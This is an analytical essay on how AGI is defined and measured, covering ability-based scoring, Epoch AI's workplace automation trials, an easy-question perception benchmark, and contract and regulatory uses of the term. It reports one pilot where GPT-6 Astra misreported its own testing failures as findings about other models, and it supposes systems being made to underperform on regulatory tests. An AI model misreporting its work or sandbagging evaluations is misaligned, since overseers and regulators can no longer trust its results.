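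Daniel Story found an inconsistency in how they treat bodies. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that some human tasks involve moving around, they call the objection biased toward humans. They also reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking did his work almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Hawking is a good example of intelligence without much movement, but a definition based on human tasks still has to specify which tasks count.

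The four assume that humans have general intelligence, an assumption they attribute to Turing. Kenny Easwaran questioned it. Turing's universality concerned computation, and a universal machine usually runs more slowly than the machine it imitates. If intelligence includes acting well in the time available, the universal machine may be the less intelligent of the two. The four acknowledge that some people deny that even humans are general, and call this view coherent and philosophically interesting, but they set it aside as too far from most discussions of AI. Their argument therefore can't persuade LeCun, who would agree that machines should meet the same standard as people and conclude that neither is general.

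They also disagree with Goldfeder and colleagues about speed of learning. Critics complain that language models need far more examples than children do. The four answer that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who reaches the same level in one. This is true of chess, but the fast learner would probably do better if both players had to learn something new. Skill and speed of learning are both worth measuring, and people have used "AGI" to mean either one.

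Others have since made similar claims. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was here. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". In AI, "jagged" commonly describes ability that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that seem easier.

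### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues measured this unevenness using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on which mental abilities tend to go together in people. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests to measure each one in AI, and made each worth ten points. They define AGI as a system that scores all hundred points.

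| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

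These tests cover what well-educated people can usually do, so GPT-5 could get full marks in mathematics without proving anything new, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 would add nothing to the total. The two scored models are now well behind the best, but stronger models can gain points only where GPT-5 fell short, most obviously in memory. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories, which includes learning a user's preferences and applying them later, and remembering the gist of a story.

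Equal weighting is a simple choice that doesn't reflect a finding about intelligence. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 44%. If storing memories were left out, it would score 63%. Multiplying the ten scores together would give it 0, because one of them is zero. The weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, since 100% requires full marks in every ability, but they affect how close a system seems to be.

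It is also unclear whether AGI should require full marks. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation, so it would be strange to say that he lacked general intelligence, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Chen and his colleagues could cite Molaison to argue that a system with no long-term memory can be generally intelligent, but an employer could use the same case to argue that such a system can't take over most jobs.

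*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for its well-tested methods and clear comparison group. But it finds the definition unclear about whether a system may rely on someone to prompt it. It also concludes that the 2025 systems don't match a well-educated adult in the strong sense, which requires parity across all the abilities.

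A deeper reason for caution about human tests is that, in people, they can measure more than the task being tested, because human abilities go together. An adult who passes a bar exam can almost certainly remember a client's name the next day. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine's score doesn't necessarily mean it can do the other things a person with that score could do. Testing ten abilities instead of one reduces the problem, but psychologists drew up the list from patterns in human data, and abilities that always occur together in people may not in machines.

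### Whether abilities come together in machines

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, so a single number is a useful summary. But Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the ranking of models can change with the subject. GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 166 to 164, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

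Epoch has also tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how researchers gave six models 11 tasks in October, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

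In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders judged the models' work by the requirements they would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work like coding than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

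*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index. Two of Anthropic's models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

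A 17-point difference between two models with about the same index score is good evidence that equal scores on standard tests don't guarantee equal success at work. "None" is less informative than it sounds, though. In October the researchers had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks as soon as models master them, models will fail at whatever is left. The chart task also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that employers hand over work one task at a time and that no particular day marks the arrival of AGI.

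Google researchers looked for gaps among very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group are slight variations on one another. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

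They scored 18 models in two ways. The first score was the share of single answers that were right, which was 96% to 98% for the best five models. The second, stricter score was the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group four times each and get all 16 answers right. On this score, the best five averaged 85.8%, and the worst of twelve representative models got 18.6%. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these problems than with text.

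If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual average was 85.8%, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain groups of questions, with the rest nearly free of them. This looks more like a set of particular weak spots than carelessness. But the best five models got at least one answer right in every group, so none of their weak spots was a complete inability.

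People who think AGI has arrived can point out that humans made more mistakes. Four people answered the original question in each group with only pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were right. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%. The question selection even favored people, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of the four people got it right and at least one of an earlier set of models had failed it at least once. But the researchers didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how consistent an individual would be.

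Critics can answer that the kind of mistake matters. A person who miscounts the mugs was probably distracted and will get it right on a second look. It is much stranger for a system that can help prove the hardest theorems to keep failing at the same simple picture. Goldfeder and colleagues could see this as specialization, with mathematics among the strengths and vision among the weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues could see it as the uneven profile they measured in 2025, but with smaller gaps.

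The gap between test scores and practical results is widest in paid work. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post noted that GPT-5, which scored 57% on the ten abilities, automated only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two figures measure different things, since a whole project can fail because of one missing ability, but the difference shows that the 57% score was a poor measure of how close GPT-5 was to replacing workers.

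There is also some evidence for generality. Mantell and Stewart describe tests with Slay the Spire, a strategy game from nearly a decade ago that models could have read a great deal about. The sequel came out only in 2026, yet GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, and top human players win about 95% of the time, but the model evidently wasn't relying only on what it had read about the older game.

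### A scientific kind, an engineering goal and a contract trigger

People use the term "AGI" for three purposes, which require different things of it.

Scientists classify things into kinds so that they can infer some properties from others. If a lump of metal is gold, a chemist knows its density and melting point without measuring them. For AGI to be such a kind, knowing that a system was AGI would have to let us predict how well it does on tasks nobody has tried. At present it allows some predictions, since strong models tend to be strong at many things, but it isn't enough to predict a 17-point difference at office work or trouble with a neon sign. AGI is a weaker scientific kind than its defenders suggest, but not as empty as phlogiston. A profile of a model's separate abilities is more useful to researchers who want to predict what it will do.

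Engineers can work toward a goal such as a word processor or a safer car without any theory of what its functions have in common. AGI works reasonably well as a loose name for the goal of building one system that can do or learn a wide range of things. More specific measures are useful because a team can't decide what to do next from such a broad goal. For example, a team could plan an experiment around GPT-5's zero for storing memories, but not around its total of 57%. Two teams that say they are working on AGI may also want incompatible things, so they need to say whether they are trying to match a person, outperform workers or shorten learning times.

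A contract or a law needs the most precise definition, because somebody may have to decide whether its condition has been met, and the parties may have opposite interests. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement in which some of Microsoft's rights would change once OpenAI reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had been reached, but the panel would still need a definition. In 2026, Chen and his colleagues said that AGI existed, Hassabis put it five to ten years away, and LeCun denied that general intelligence was possible at all. A panel whose members held these three views would have had little chance of agreeing.

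Regulators face the same problem. Mitchell and Wang both told Scientific American that the choice of definition could change how AI policies apply, and Wang considered it impossible to write one regulation that fits every definition. A law could avoid the term "AGI" and name a measurable condition, such as a system completing half of a set of freelance projects as well as professionals do. A court could check that condition, but companies would have a reason to manipulate the result. A company that benefits from meeting the condition could train its system on similar projects, while one that wants to avoid regulation could make its system underperform during the test. Regulators would therefore have to keep the projects secret and replace them regularly.
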